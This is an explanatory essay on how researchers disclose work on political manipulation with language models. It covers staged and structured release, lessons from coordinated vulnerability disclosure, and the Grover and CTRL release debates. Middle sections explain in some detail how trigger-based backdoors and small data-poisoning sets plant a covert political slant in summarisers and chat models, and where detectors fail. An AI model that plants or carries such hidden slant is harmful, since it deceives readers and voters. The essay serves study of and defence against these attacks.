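# Disclosure norms for research on manipulating political content with language models

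## What researchers disclose, to whom and when

Disclosure norms are the customs and written rules by which researchers decide how much of a potentially harmful result to publish, who sees it first and when everyone else does. Computer security researchers have debated such norms for decades. Language model researchers began the same debate in earnest in February 2019 and have not yet settled it for work on political manipulation.

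To find out whether a model can write propaganda that people believe, researchers usually have to make it write some. To find out whether a chatbot can move voters, they have to build one that tries. Disclosure is difficult because they finish the study with both a result that election officials and online platforms could use and a system that carries out the manipulation they studied, and they have to decide what to do with each.

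Four kinds of demonstration raise the problem:

- **Generated propaganda:** a model writes false or one-sided news stories and posts.
- **Slanted summaries:** a model condenses a text so that a party or politician comes out better or worse than in the original.
- **Persuasive chatbots:** a model talks with people about a candidate or policy, and researchers measure whether opinions shift.
- **Fake commenters:** a model joins an online discussion posing as one or many ordinary citizens.

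Any of them could serve an influence operation, an organised effort to shift public opinion, usually while hiding who is behind it. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) asked members of a mailing list for text generation specialists which misuses they were aware of. The answers included persuasive text, social media bots and disinformation at scale. Only 23 of the 400 to 500 members replied, too few to show how widespread the worry is. One respondent called the question ridiculous because it could also be asked of matches or a hammer.

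The hammer objection is a good reason to define terms narrowly. Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) restrict dual use to the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent, and they exclude tasks whose primary use is harmful. Van Miltenburg prefers an older, wider sense that includes any unintended harm to people. Demonstrations of political manipulation fit the narrower definition awkwardly because the team means well but builds a system whose purpose is to manipulate. The protective use comes from the study around the system. Much of this work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. In political red-teaming, the weakness may be in the model, the platform that carries the text, or the person reading it.

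### The parts of a disclosure

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, objected early on to treating publication as a yes-or-no choice. They sorted the options by content, timing and distribution: what goes out, when, and to whom. Their menu of content stretches from a bare concept, through training data and source code, to a fully runnable system. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, drew up a similar list, from basic insights to easy-to-use tools. Neither list has a separate place for prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. With prompts added, the ladder has seven rungs, from least to most usable:

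| Part | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The finding | Know that the manipulation works, and how well |
| A general description | Understand the approach and, with enough skill, start to rebuild it |
| Prompts | Repeat the behaviour on a model already within reach |
| Data | Train another model to behave the same way |
| Code | Run the method without writing the software |
| Model weights | Skip the training and its cost |
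| A ready tool | Use the system with no technical skill |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The operational parts of a method are the pieces that make it run, from prompts up to model weights. A working method is a misuse technique published with enough detail or code that others can run it. A very thorough description can therefore be a working method even without code.

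Who benefits from a disclosure depends on what researchers release. Shevlane and Dafoe reason that code helps less capable attackers most, because capable ones could reconstruct it from the paper, and that weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. Even disclosing only that something is possible carries some risk, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard, because the news may reach people who had not thought of trying it.

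This order is only approximate. If a study used a commercial chatbot, a single prompt may be the entire system, so publishing the prompt is close to publishing a tool. Withholding one component also does not always stop people from using a system. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the case of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them a fully working model.

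### Audiences and timing

A research team can share its work with audiences smaller than the general public, such as the company whose model or platform the study used, election authorities, journal reviewers and other researchers. Ovadya and Whittlestone list ways to restrict sharing, including approving requests one by one, recognising certain people or organisations as safe after an audit, and sharing within a group of laboratories that trust each other. The makers of Grover, a model built at the University of Washington to write fake news for study, for a time sent the weights of its larger versions to researchers who asked by email. Shevlane points out that under all such arrangements, recipients can easily pass information on, and the team that shared it can never take it back.

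Structured access means letting people use a model or dataset under conditions, without giving them a copy. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users reach the model through a website or other interface, where the developer controls who can use it and what they may ask for. The developer keeps the weights and training code, so users cannot remove the restrictions or build an unrestricted version. The developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

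Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places whole systems on six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. The level alone does not determine how many people can use a system. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates availability from accessibility, because a released component is useless to people who have no practical means of running it. Openly released weights that need a room full of specialised chips are accessible to few people, while a small model that can write passable forum comments on a laptop is accessible to many more.

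A team can publish at once, fix a date in advance, review the risk every couple of months, or wait for an event such as another group publishing the same technique. Staged release means publishing a model or tool in steps, from weaker to stronger versions, and watching for misuse between steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A team can also stage a release by audience. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a version in which outside auditors and expert red-teamers get the model before the public does, and the developer adds safeguards in response to what they find.

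### An invented example

Suppose a town will vote on a tram line in eight weeks, and a university team has built a program that writes comments about the referendum in the voices of invented residents. The team trained a downloadable model on real posts from the local forum. In a closed test, volunteers thought real people had written most of the comments, and learned afterward what they had been reading.

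Suppose a study finds that a language model can write comments that pass as residents' posts on a town's online forum. If the researchers disclose only this finding, the forum's operator and the election office learn that such comments might go unnoticed, but nobody can check the result. If they also describe the test design and the type of model, other researchers can judge the experiment, but a competent campaign consultant could probably also work out what to commission. Releasing the prompts, code and weights would allow exact replication, but it would also let anyone create a few hundred fake residents within days. Releasing the data raises a separate problem because it contains what actual townspeople wrote. Once the code was public, a polished tool would add almost nothing for science.

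One reasonable plan is to give the forum's operator a large sample of the comments now so that it can test its filters, tell the election office the finding, and publish the paper, with the description, after the vote. The team keeps the weights on its own server, where other researchers can query the model. A team that judged the risk differently might put the paper and the code online the same afternoon, arguing that eight weeks is long enough for the town to prepare and that anybody could build this anyway.

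The last part of that argument concerns counterfactual possession, Shevlane and Dafoe's term for the chance that someone would have had the knowledge without the publication. If that chance is high, secrecy does little to protect the town. The two plans also differ in how easily the team can correct a mistake, because it can release withheld material later but can't take back what it has already released. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this one-way movement the access ratchet.

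### Where coordinated disclosure comes from

The idea of warning the forum before the public comes from computer security, where coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Many people call this responsible disclosure. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects that name as too vague, because a finder may think it is enough to inform the software's maker, when the goal is to get a fix to users.

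The practice grew out of a dispute between software vendors (the companies or projects that make the software) and the people who found flaws in their products. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) recounts that under private disclosure, a finder reported a flaw to the vendor, and the vendor decided whether to tell anyone else. Finders who got tired of vendors' silence turned to full disclosure and published everything, often without warning the vendor.

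In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University announced, as a compromise, that it would publish newly discovered software flaws within 45 days, whether or not a repair (a patch) was ready (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Allan Paller, research director of a security training institute, criticized the wait, telling Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days." CERT/CC would describe the flaws but refused to distribute exploits, the working attack code, because in its experience they helped few people and harmed many more.

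CERT/CC still waits 45 days before publishing a software flaw, counted from the first attempt to reach the vendor, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If the vendor answers, the two work on a patch during that time and, where they can, share it privately with other companies whose products depend on the software. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the wait is shorter if there is evidence of active attacks and longer if the flaw requires a change to a technical standard. The policy also allows early notice to anyone trusted who can contribute to a solution, including operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for software flaws, tells only the vendor by default because it has seen wider circulation lead to leaks and slower patches.

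Project Zero also has the best evidence that deadlines work. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Under a 90-day deadline, vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws in time by July 2025. There is no comparable percentage for the earlier period, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but one vendor's responses became 40 per cent faster over seven years. That July, Willis (2025) announced that the team would begin naming the vendor, the product and the dates about a week after reporting each flaw, and would still publish the technical details at the usual time.

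Language models have since led to shorter disclosure periods. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero therefore publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is cutting its period faster. According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 it will wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90. Anthropic says the old norms assumed that flaws were fixed at human speed and that someone else was unlikely to find the same one. Waiting to publish is useful only while the finding stays secret, whether it is a bug or a manipulative prompt.

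Political persuasion, however, often has no vendor to notify and no patch to wait for. Where there is a vendor, such as a company whose chatbot invents residents in violation of the company's own rules, researchers may not know how to reach it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know these channels existed. Eight of the 12 coordinate with other organisations, and only three accept anonymous reports. The paper defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition would cover the chatbot's invented residents but not the trust that forum readers place in their neighbours. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would route each report to subscribers,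 for instance sending reports about a Llama model to its maker, Meta. Such centres would help the tram-line team report the model's behaviour, but would not help it address the readers' trust.

Researchers take four approaches to disclosure. Some favor open publication because they think attackers will get the method anyway and defenders need the complete system to prepare. Others favor withholding or staged release, keeping back the most capable versions until people understand the risks better. A third group publishes the findings and supporting evidence but withholds the operational parts. A fourth considers publication only after asking whether the team treated the people it experimented on acceptably.

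## A published method in detail: a summariser trained to slant

In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, two computer scientists at Cornell Tech, published a way to build a summariser that works normally unless an article mentions a chosen name, in which case it writes a more positive summary. They called the method model spinning, which means training a model to slant its output only when the input contains a chosen word. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) tested it on news summaries. Their longer paper, *Spinning Language Models* (2021), added translation and free text generation, and they presented it at a leading security conference in May 2022. They withheld very little, and later research makes it possible to judge the value of their disclosure choices.

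### How the slant gets in

Model spinning is a kind of backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. Earlier backdoors made a model plainly wrong. For example, a doctored classifier would label a hostile text as friendly whenever the trigger appeared. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead wanted output that a reader would still accept as a decent summary.

Developers train an ordinary summariser by comparing its output with summaries that people wrote. Model spinning adds a second model to the training, one already trained to classify text, for instance by whether it sounds positive. The researchers put the trigger word into copies of the training articles. On those copies, the training rewards the summariser both for staying close to the human summary and for producing text that the second model scores as having the intended slant. On articles without the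 trigger, the training discourages the slant, so that it stays hidden in normal use.

The second model takes finished text as input, but a summariser in training produces only a set of probabilities for each word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a way to feed those probabilities directly to the second model, as a sort of blended word, and to pass its output back to the summariser. This nudges the summariser's whole range of word choices rather than inserting a stock phrase that a filter could search for.

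The two researchers took this approach because they had no slanted summaries to train on. Nobody has written thousands of flattering summaries about someone who entered politics last month. Writing them by hand would be slow, and generating them automatically seemed circular to the researchers because it required the kind of machine they were trying to build.

The method works only on tasks with several acceptable outputs, such as summarisation. Labelling each word in a sentence as a noun or a verb has one right answer, so any change is a mistake. One of the test articles was about a lion that had escaped from a South African national park. With a positive slant, the summariser wrote of "a badass lion". With a negative slant, it mentioned that a lion had mauled a woman the week before. The article did report that attack, but it happened at a different park.

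Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured quality with ROUGE-1, which counts how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. When they report that a slanted model kept its accuracy, they mean this word overlap, which is a poor guide to truth. The "badass" summary scored slightly higher than the summary from the untouched model. In another pair of examples, the normal summary says that the tyre maker Michelin bought a company for an undisclosed sum, and the slanted one gives the price as £1.5bn.

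### Results

The main test used BBC news articles and a mid-sized summariser, with "Bolshevik" as the trigger word. A sentiment classifier rated 41.2 per cent of the original model's summaries as positive, compared with 65.3 per cent of the spun model's when the trigger was present. ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the trigger, the spun model stayed within a point of the original on both measures. The method could also make summaries more insulting, or make them support the claim that the news was a success or a disaster. The "disaster" slant produced the largest gain on these articles, 38.3 points.

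Results on other collections of text were much less even:

| Texts summarised | Positive, original model (%) | Positive, spun model with trigger (%) | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 41.2 | 65.3 | −1.5 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 42.7 | 54.3 | −1.3 |
| Chat dialogues | 52.3 | 75.8 | −1.5 |
| US patents | 83.6 | 91.7 | −0.2 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 48.9 | 51.3 | −3.7 |

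Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call these results similar to those on BBC news, which overstates the similarity. On Newsroom, the slant increased by only 2.5 points before rounding, and word overlap fell more than anywhere else in the table. On patents, the behaviour was poorly hidden because the share of positive summaries without the trigger dropped from 83.6 to 44.3 per cent. The loss of quality was greater in translation, where German-to-English output became 22.4 points more positive but lost 7.3 points on the usual measure of translation quality.

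The gain also depended on the trigger. Across 15 further names and phrases, it ranged from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla", with "Prime Minister" at 10.7. The gain for an invented person, "Mark De Man", was 26.8, which supports the claim that the method works for people nobody has written about.

All these percentages come from the same classifier that steered the training, and it had learned sentiment from Yelp reviews. Some of the gain may therefore reflect only the use of words that this classifier scores as positive. The free text generator's results suggest this. Its output scored 94.4 per cent positive, but in one sample the president of South Africa calls a killing "horrific" and "has fantastic protection measures". No human readers took part, and the paper leaves the question of whether slanted summaries persuade anyone to future studies. It also concedes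 that some articles are too grim for any summary to be both coherent and positive.

### Posting slant directly, or passing it on

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two threats. In what they call a platform attack, a propagandist runs the slanted summariser and posts its output on social media, where automated news summaries are common enough not to arouse suspicion. In a supply-chain attack, the propagandist introduces the slant into something other people build on, such as a public dataset or a downloadable model, and the victims then unknowingly publish slanted summaries.

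The supply-chain attack is the more alarming of the two, but the evidence for it is weaker. Adding slanted summaries to a clean model's training data raised its share of positive summaries from 41.2 to 53.7 per cent. This took 79,960 slanted examples on top of 204,045 clean ones. They made up more than a quarter of the final collection, and an attacker would struggle to hide that many from anyone who looked at the data. The share was 47.6 per cent when the researchers slanted a general-purpose model before the victim trained it to summarise, and 44.8 per cent when they slanted a finished summariser that the victim then trained further on clean articles.

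In the earlier paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same number. They proposed further training on clean articles as a repair and reported that it reduced the positive share to 45 per cent, close to the normal 41. They also found that randomly deleting a tenth of certain weights first made the repair about ten times quicker. The longer paper presents a remaining effect of about the same size as evidence that the slant survives. Both descriptions are fair, but a newsroom deciding whether to worry would want to know that ordinary retraining removes most of the effect.

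### The proposed detector

The longer paper offers a detector instead of the repair. It needs no access to the model's internals, so a platform could use it on a summarising bot that somebody else runs. The tester takes a set of ordinary articles, inserts a candidate name into each, and compares the new summaries with the originals. Most names should change a summary only a little. If one name changes the summaries far more than the others, the tester marks the model as spun, without needing to know which way it slants.

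Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran a small test of the detector on three spun models, all with "Twitter" as the trigger, using 40 company names as candidate triggers. The detector picked out the models and the trigger. It also gave a high reading for "Facebook", probably because the model treats the two names as related. The researchers then considered an attacker who trains the model to evade the detector. They argue from their experiments that this weakens the slant, because the detector looks for the same change in output that the attacker wants.

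The detector finds only names on the list. Testers have to run every article again for each name, so the computing required limits the list's length. This may be tolerable for a national election, where the candidates are known and there are few of them, but testers could easily miss a local campaigner, a newly coined slogan or the name of a bill.

### What each disclosure choice achieved

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov linked to their code in a footnote. The code let other researchers check the results and produce slanted models to test defences on. It also meant that anyone copying the method didn't have to program it themselves. But the method could be reproduced without the code, because the paper contains the complete training objective and step-by-step procedures.

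Holding back trained weights would have protected even less. The base models and the articles were public, and the researchers aimed to finish each experiment within a day on a single graphics card. With a method that needs so little computing power, a team that wanted to hinder copying would have had to withhold the description as well as the code, leaving other scientists little to examine.

The researchers' most useful choice was to publish a defence alongside the attack, which gave anyone worried about a particular summariser something to try on the day the paper came out. But the detector protects people only if a platform or model library runs it, and neither ethics statement mentions warning such organisations beforehand. Hugging Face, the public library where the researchers got their models, would have been an obvious one to tell. It could not have patched the weakness, which affects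 a whole way of training models, but it could have screened uploads.

Each paper's ethics statement is three sentences long. The 2021 statement argues that good defences require a thorough understanding of vulnerabilities and that the work will raise awareness. The later one says the researchers aimed to study the risks and develop defences. Neither weighs the release of the code or explains why the benefits should outweigh the harm, so outside critics have no reasoning to test.

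In the later statement, the researchers add that they "intentionally avoid controversial examples" and admit that the method has no such limit. The published triggers therefore include companies, the United Nations, made-up names from a list of funny ones and a defunct political movement. This kept a ready-made attack on a living politician out of the paper and spared real people some unpleasant sample text. It did little to prevent misuse, because the trigger is the part of the method that is meant to be changed. It also means the experiments show little about how the method performs on heated political subjects. Some political content remained. One test article covered a parliamentary race in Scotland, and when the summariser was set to favour success, its summary reported a Labour victory in a general election that had not yet taken place.

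### Slanted models since 2022

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) slanted a model without needing a second model to steer its training. They asked a capable commercial model to answer questions about Joe Biden with a negative slant, removed the request for slant, and trained a smaller model on the questions and answers. This removed the circular problem that had made model spinning hard in 2021, because commercial models could now write slanted text on request. With 52 such examples, 0.1 per cent of the training data, the smaller model's negative answers about Biden rose from none to 40 per cent. Any discussion of Biden could trigger the slant, not just a particular word.

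Yan and colleagues made different disclosure choices. They used a living politician, abortion and the company OpenAI as topics, and wrote in a footnote that they did not intend to provide "a comprehensive attack recipe". Yet they put their code and training data online. Defensive researchers Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) used the same material in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* for more than 1,000 tests of planted slant and its removal.

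Das and colleagues assumed that the attacker is the company or group that builds the model, and so can use as much slanted data as it likes. They had another model grade the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. An untouched model scored 0.13. Models trained by Yan and colleagues' method to be negative averaged between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on how the team prepared the data. Training for positive slant had little effect, with a best score of 0.10. Positive slant was the main finding in the 2021 work, but the starting points differ. Chat models are already agreeable about most things, whereas summaries of BBC news are more often gloomy than not, so there was room to make them brighter.

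They also tested two ways of removing the slant without knowing the trigger. One retrains the suspect model to smooth out irregularities in its internal activity, and it lowered the model's general test scores. The other compares the model's word choices with those of a clean model and overrides the suspicious ones. It worked better but requires running two models at once. All the experiments used Llama 2, a model family from 2023, so they are weak evidence about the much larger systems of 2026.

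In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) planted a hostile view of one public figure in four small models, using 100 slanted question-and-answer pairs. Afterwards, between 73 and 88 per cent of the models' answers about that person were negative. The team released code and data, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had, but gave the person a pseudonym in the paper. Their ethics statement goes further than the earlier ones. In it, they acknowledge that attackers could use the team's audit to check whether their own models would be caught, but judge that defenders gain more.

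That audit puts the same questions to several models in different wordings and flags a model whose answers are both unusually uniform and unlike the others'. It flagged at least 71 per cent of the questions about the targeted person in each doctored model. It also flagged ordinary models on nine of 12 sensitive topics, including GPT-4o for its answers on moderate climate policies, so a flag justifies a closer look but does not prove tampering. The tester still has to supply the topics in advance, a limitation the audit shares with the candidate list.

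A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 does not need a list. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is aimed at hidden behaviour in a model's weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts text that the model has memorised and searches it for likely triggers, without knowing what the hidden behaviour is. It needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on proprietary systems. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 doctored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

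Those 41 models, however, produced a fixed output when triggered, whereas a slanted summary is different every time. According to the same analysis, the scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a similar weakness in other recent detectors, which mostly assume a narrow, explicit trigger and do poorly on misinformation. A newer technique, presented in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), may help with the search. Researchers tested it on a model that misbehaved when a prompt began with a special deployment tag. The technique found a cluster of phrases about deployment that were close enough to give an investigator a lead, though none of them triggered the behaviour.

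Small slants are also hard to tell from ordinary errors. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that, with no attacker involved, models summarising news interviews turned neutral material negative between 7.3 and 8.6 per cent of the time. A planted slant as faint as the one on Newsroom could easily be mistaken for one of these unintended changes.

### What the method adds when an instruction will do

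A propagandist can now get slanted summaries with a written instruction, without training a model. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) told nine models to summarise 1,000 news articles from a left or right perspective, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the results. The labels matched the requested slant for 95 per cent of Grok 4's left summaries and 83 per cent of its right ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 89 and 61 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro was itself one of the nine models tested, and a label of "left" does not mean that a summary would sway a reader.

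This makes model spinning nearly useless for the platform attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that their method makes sense only if the attacker does not control the text going into the model, since an attacker who did could add the slant directly. In the platform attack, the attacker runs the summariser and posts its output, and so controls that text.

Training still has an advantage with small models. When asked to slant summaries to the right, none of the four small downloadable models in Kennedy and colleagues' test succeeded with more than 17 per cent of them. Yan and colleagues' small model gave negative answers about Biden 11 per cent of the time when openly instructed to, and 44.5 per cent of the time after training on 520 slanted examples. The commercial model that had written the examples reached 44 per cent with an instruction alone. An attacker could therefore have got about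 the same result by paying to use the commercial model, so training the small one matters mainly to someone who wants to work offline or avoid a company's monitoring.

The larger advantage is concealment. Users of a slanted model never ask for the slant, and they may have good reason to trust the tool, since *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports the finding in its title. Training puts the slant in the model's weights, which leaves no written instruction to find. A company could instead tilt its own chatbot with a hidden instruction, but Yan and colleagues point out that users sometimes coax such instructions out of a model and that a reviewer may find them in the logs.

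An attacker who wants that concealment no longer needs the 2021 code. It is simpler to generate a few hundred slanted answers and train on them, and this works on the chat models people now use. The original paper's lasting contribution is the idea of a slant that appears only for a chosen subject, and withholding the code would not have kept that idea secret.

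## The case for open publication

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov published model spinning almost in full, but defended that choice in only a few sentences. Other researchers argued for openness at greater length in 2019, after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns about malicious use and called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers felt that the decision damaged academic openness and made the work harder to replicate. People in AI policy mostly welcomed it.

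Critics of withholding language models argued that capable attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed real models to study, and that secrecy offers poor protection. They added that nobody can check closed research and that withholding concentrates power in a few companies. A university team acted on the first two arguments by building a fake news generator and then releasing it for free.

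### Grover, a generator built for detection

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and can also be adapted to detect them. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to study this kind of attack before anyone used it on a large scale. Existing models wrote fluently but were hard to control, and a propagandist needs an article that makes a particular point in a particular style.

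The language model Grover treats a news article as five fields: website, date, authors, headline and body. In training, the researchers randomly divided each article's fields into two groups, and the model learned to write one group from the other. A user can supply some fields and have Grover write the rest. For example, given a headline about a link between vaccines and autism, it wrote an article in the style of the New York Times. The researchers trained three sizes of the model on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), as many as the GPT-2 model that OpenAI was withholding.

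Paid online workers read propaganda and ordinary journalism, some written by people and some by the language model Grover. They rated 100 articles of each kind from 1 to 3 on whether they seemed to come from a trustworthy source. Propaganda written by people, from sites such as Infowars and Natural News, averaged 2.19, while Grover's versions averaged 2.42. Zellers and colleagues conclude that Grover easily fools people, but the test does not fully support this. They say the question emphasises style, and they did not measure whether readers believed the claims. Grover's imitations of ordinary journalism also scored lower than journalism written by people.

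The team built the detector by training a slightly earlier copy of Grover to tell 5,000 Grover articles from 5,000 real ones. They trained other models the same way for comparison. Half the articles in the main test were real, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Detector | Size (parameters) | Accuracy on the largest Grover's articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6 |
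| Grover, middle | 355 million | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 |
| BERT, a Google model | 340 million | 68.0 |
| FastText, a much simpler program | 11 million | 63.8 |

The paper's summary compares Grover's 92 per cent accuracy with 73 per cent for the best existing detectors, but much of that gap comes from size. Grover beats a GPT-2 of equal size by about nine points, and moving from the middle Grover to the largest adds another 12. The gain from size is a good argument for releasing the largest model, because a defender with only the middle one would misjudge about one article in five instead of one in 12.

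Grover detects its own writing well because it picks each word from a shortlist of likely candidates, whereas people occasionally use an unlikely word. Over a long article, the absence of unlikely words reveals that the text is machine-written. A detector built from the same model ranks the candidates in nearly the same order, so it can tell where the shortlist ended. The 92 per cent figure therefore describes a convenient case, in which the defender has almost exactly the attacker's model. Grover did flag 96 per cent of articles by the largest GPT-2 without training on any of them, but GPT-2 has the same basic design.

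Another experiment supports the claim that defenders need a generator of their own. Zellers and colleagues imagined a platform that had caught only 16 to 256 of an attacker's articles. A detector trained on only those articles did no better than guessing. When the researchers added thousands of articles from the middle-sized Grover model, accuracy rose to about 78 per cent. However, the added articles could have come from a published collection, without anyone releasing the generator.

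### How and why the team released it

Zellers and colleagues wrote that "release of generators is critical", but they released their own generator, Grover, in stages over about three months. In June 2019, they put its code and the two smaller models online. They gave the largest model to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. In September, they dropped the application form and let anyone download the largest model, reasoning that several months had passed and other groups had released large models. People still had to request the news dataset through a form.

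Rowan Zellers, the paper's first author, defended the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), arguing partly that attackers could easily build their own model. Collecting the data had cost $10,000 and training the largest model $25,000, and serious adversaries "have far more money and resources". Costs have since fallen sharply. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the price of training a model of GPT-2's class at around $20.

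That fall in cost shows how little lasting protection secrecy would have given, but it is weaker evidence about the decision in 2019. A government could easily have spent $35,000 then, while a lone troll probably could not. Shevlane and Dafoe object to the argument on these grounds, saying researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

Zellers also argued that defensive researchers need the weights to study how attackers might adapt and to build detectors. Zellers thought that a website where researchers could query the model without seeing its weights would either fail to stop misuse or hinder defensive work, and that locking down prototypes "might amplify rather than prevent threats".

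The remaining reason was that Grover was not yet good enough to do much damage. Its articles contained detectable errors, and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. This reason has weakened the most since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in which current commercial models outperformed real campaign advertisements. Persuading someone in a survey differs from passing off a false news story, but poor writing is no longer a reason to call a model safe to release. Zellers expected stronger models and cited them as a reason to start defensive research early.

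Zellers was less satisfied with how the team had made the decision. The team had written its rules for sharing the largest model "in a completely unilateral way", and another group could have chosen different ones the next day. Zellers wanted community norms that would encourage full reproducibility but discourage researchers from releasing an attack before they had a defence against it.

### CTRL and Socher's change of argument

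Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, supported open publication on two different grounds. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. In September 2019, Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.63 billion parameters and was then the largest publicly available language model. Users steer it with labels for the type of text, such as "Reviews" or "Horror", or with a web address whose wording suggests a publisher, date and topic.

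*Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, a Salesforce announcement that Shevlane and Dafoe attribute to Socher, accepts that generated text could influence political decisions. It compares the field to information security and argues that "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers can expose misuse and guard against it.

Socher could consistently support releasing a harmless model because it needs no restriction and a dangerous one because it needs study. But if both harmlessness and danger favour release, the decision depends on whether the model helps defenders more than attackers, not on how dangerous it is. Salesforce offered little evidence that CTRL would help defenders more. In its announcement, the company said it hoped the model would advance research into detecting generated text.

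CTRL has a feature that ranks the kinds of source most likely to have produced a sentence. Its top match for "Global warming is a lie" was a forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a full stop, and a forum for simple explanations when it didn't. Salesforce warned that the ranking does not measure truth.

Salesforce released its model openly but took precautions. The accompanying paper, *CTRL* (2019), calls openness and replicability "central aspects of the scientific ethos" and argues that voluntary moratoriums have a poor historical record. Before the release, the researchers considered how people might misuse the model and had experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, review their plans while there was still time to change them. They published a code of conduct with the model but acknowledged that it had no legal force. They also asked users to email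 them about what they were doing with the model, though they would hear only from those willing to write.

### Secrecy without a patch

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected within weeks to OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure". EFF pointed out that responsible disclosure in computer security always ends in publication. OpenAI had announced no date or plan for a full release, though in May it said it would release the model in stages. There was also no vendor to fix the problem, because the weakness lay in how people respond to convincing text. "It is us, and society as a whole, who must be informed", EFF wrote. It expected the risks of withholding the work to grow as powerful institutions reproduced it while the public knew little about it.

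In political research, delaying publication can sometimes lower the risk. In the invented example of the tram-line referendum, an eight-week delay would protect that town's vote but not a later vote in another town.

Shevlane and Dafoe agree that the analogy with software is poor, but they think this weakens the case for publishing. Disclosing a software flaw helps defenders largely because the vendor can write a patch in weeks and send it to everyone. Changing how people judge what they read is slower and more expensive, so publication brings less protection. The lack of a comparable patch is therefore a problem for Socher and Zellers as well as for OpenAI, since all of them borrowed their reasoning from computer security. EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but asked it to at least give academic researchers full access.

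Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued that public awareness helps protect people from deceptive technologies. His article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), distinguishes these technologies, such as photo editing, from destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons. Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know what they can do, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Stalin could deceive people by removing his enemies from photographs because few knew about such tricks at the time. Photoshop later made the tricks available to everyone, and in Zhang's view society became more sceptical.

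The argument is a stronger reason to publish the finding than to publish the weights. Zhang answered that working software reaches people who never read research announcements, and gave the example of a popular website that shows portraits of non-existent people. But such a website can run on a model that its owner keeps private.

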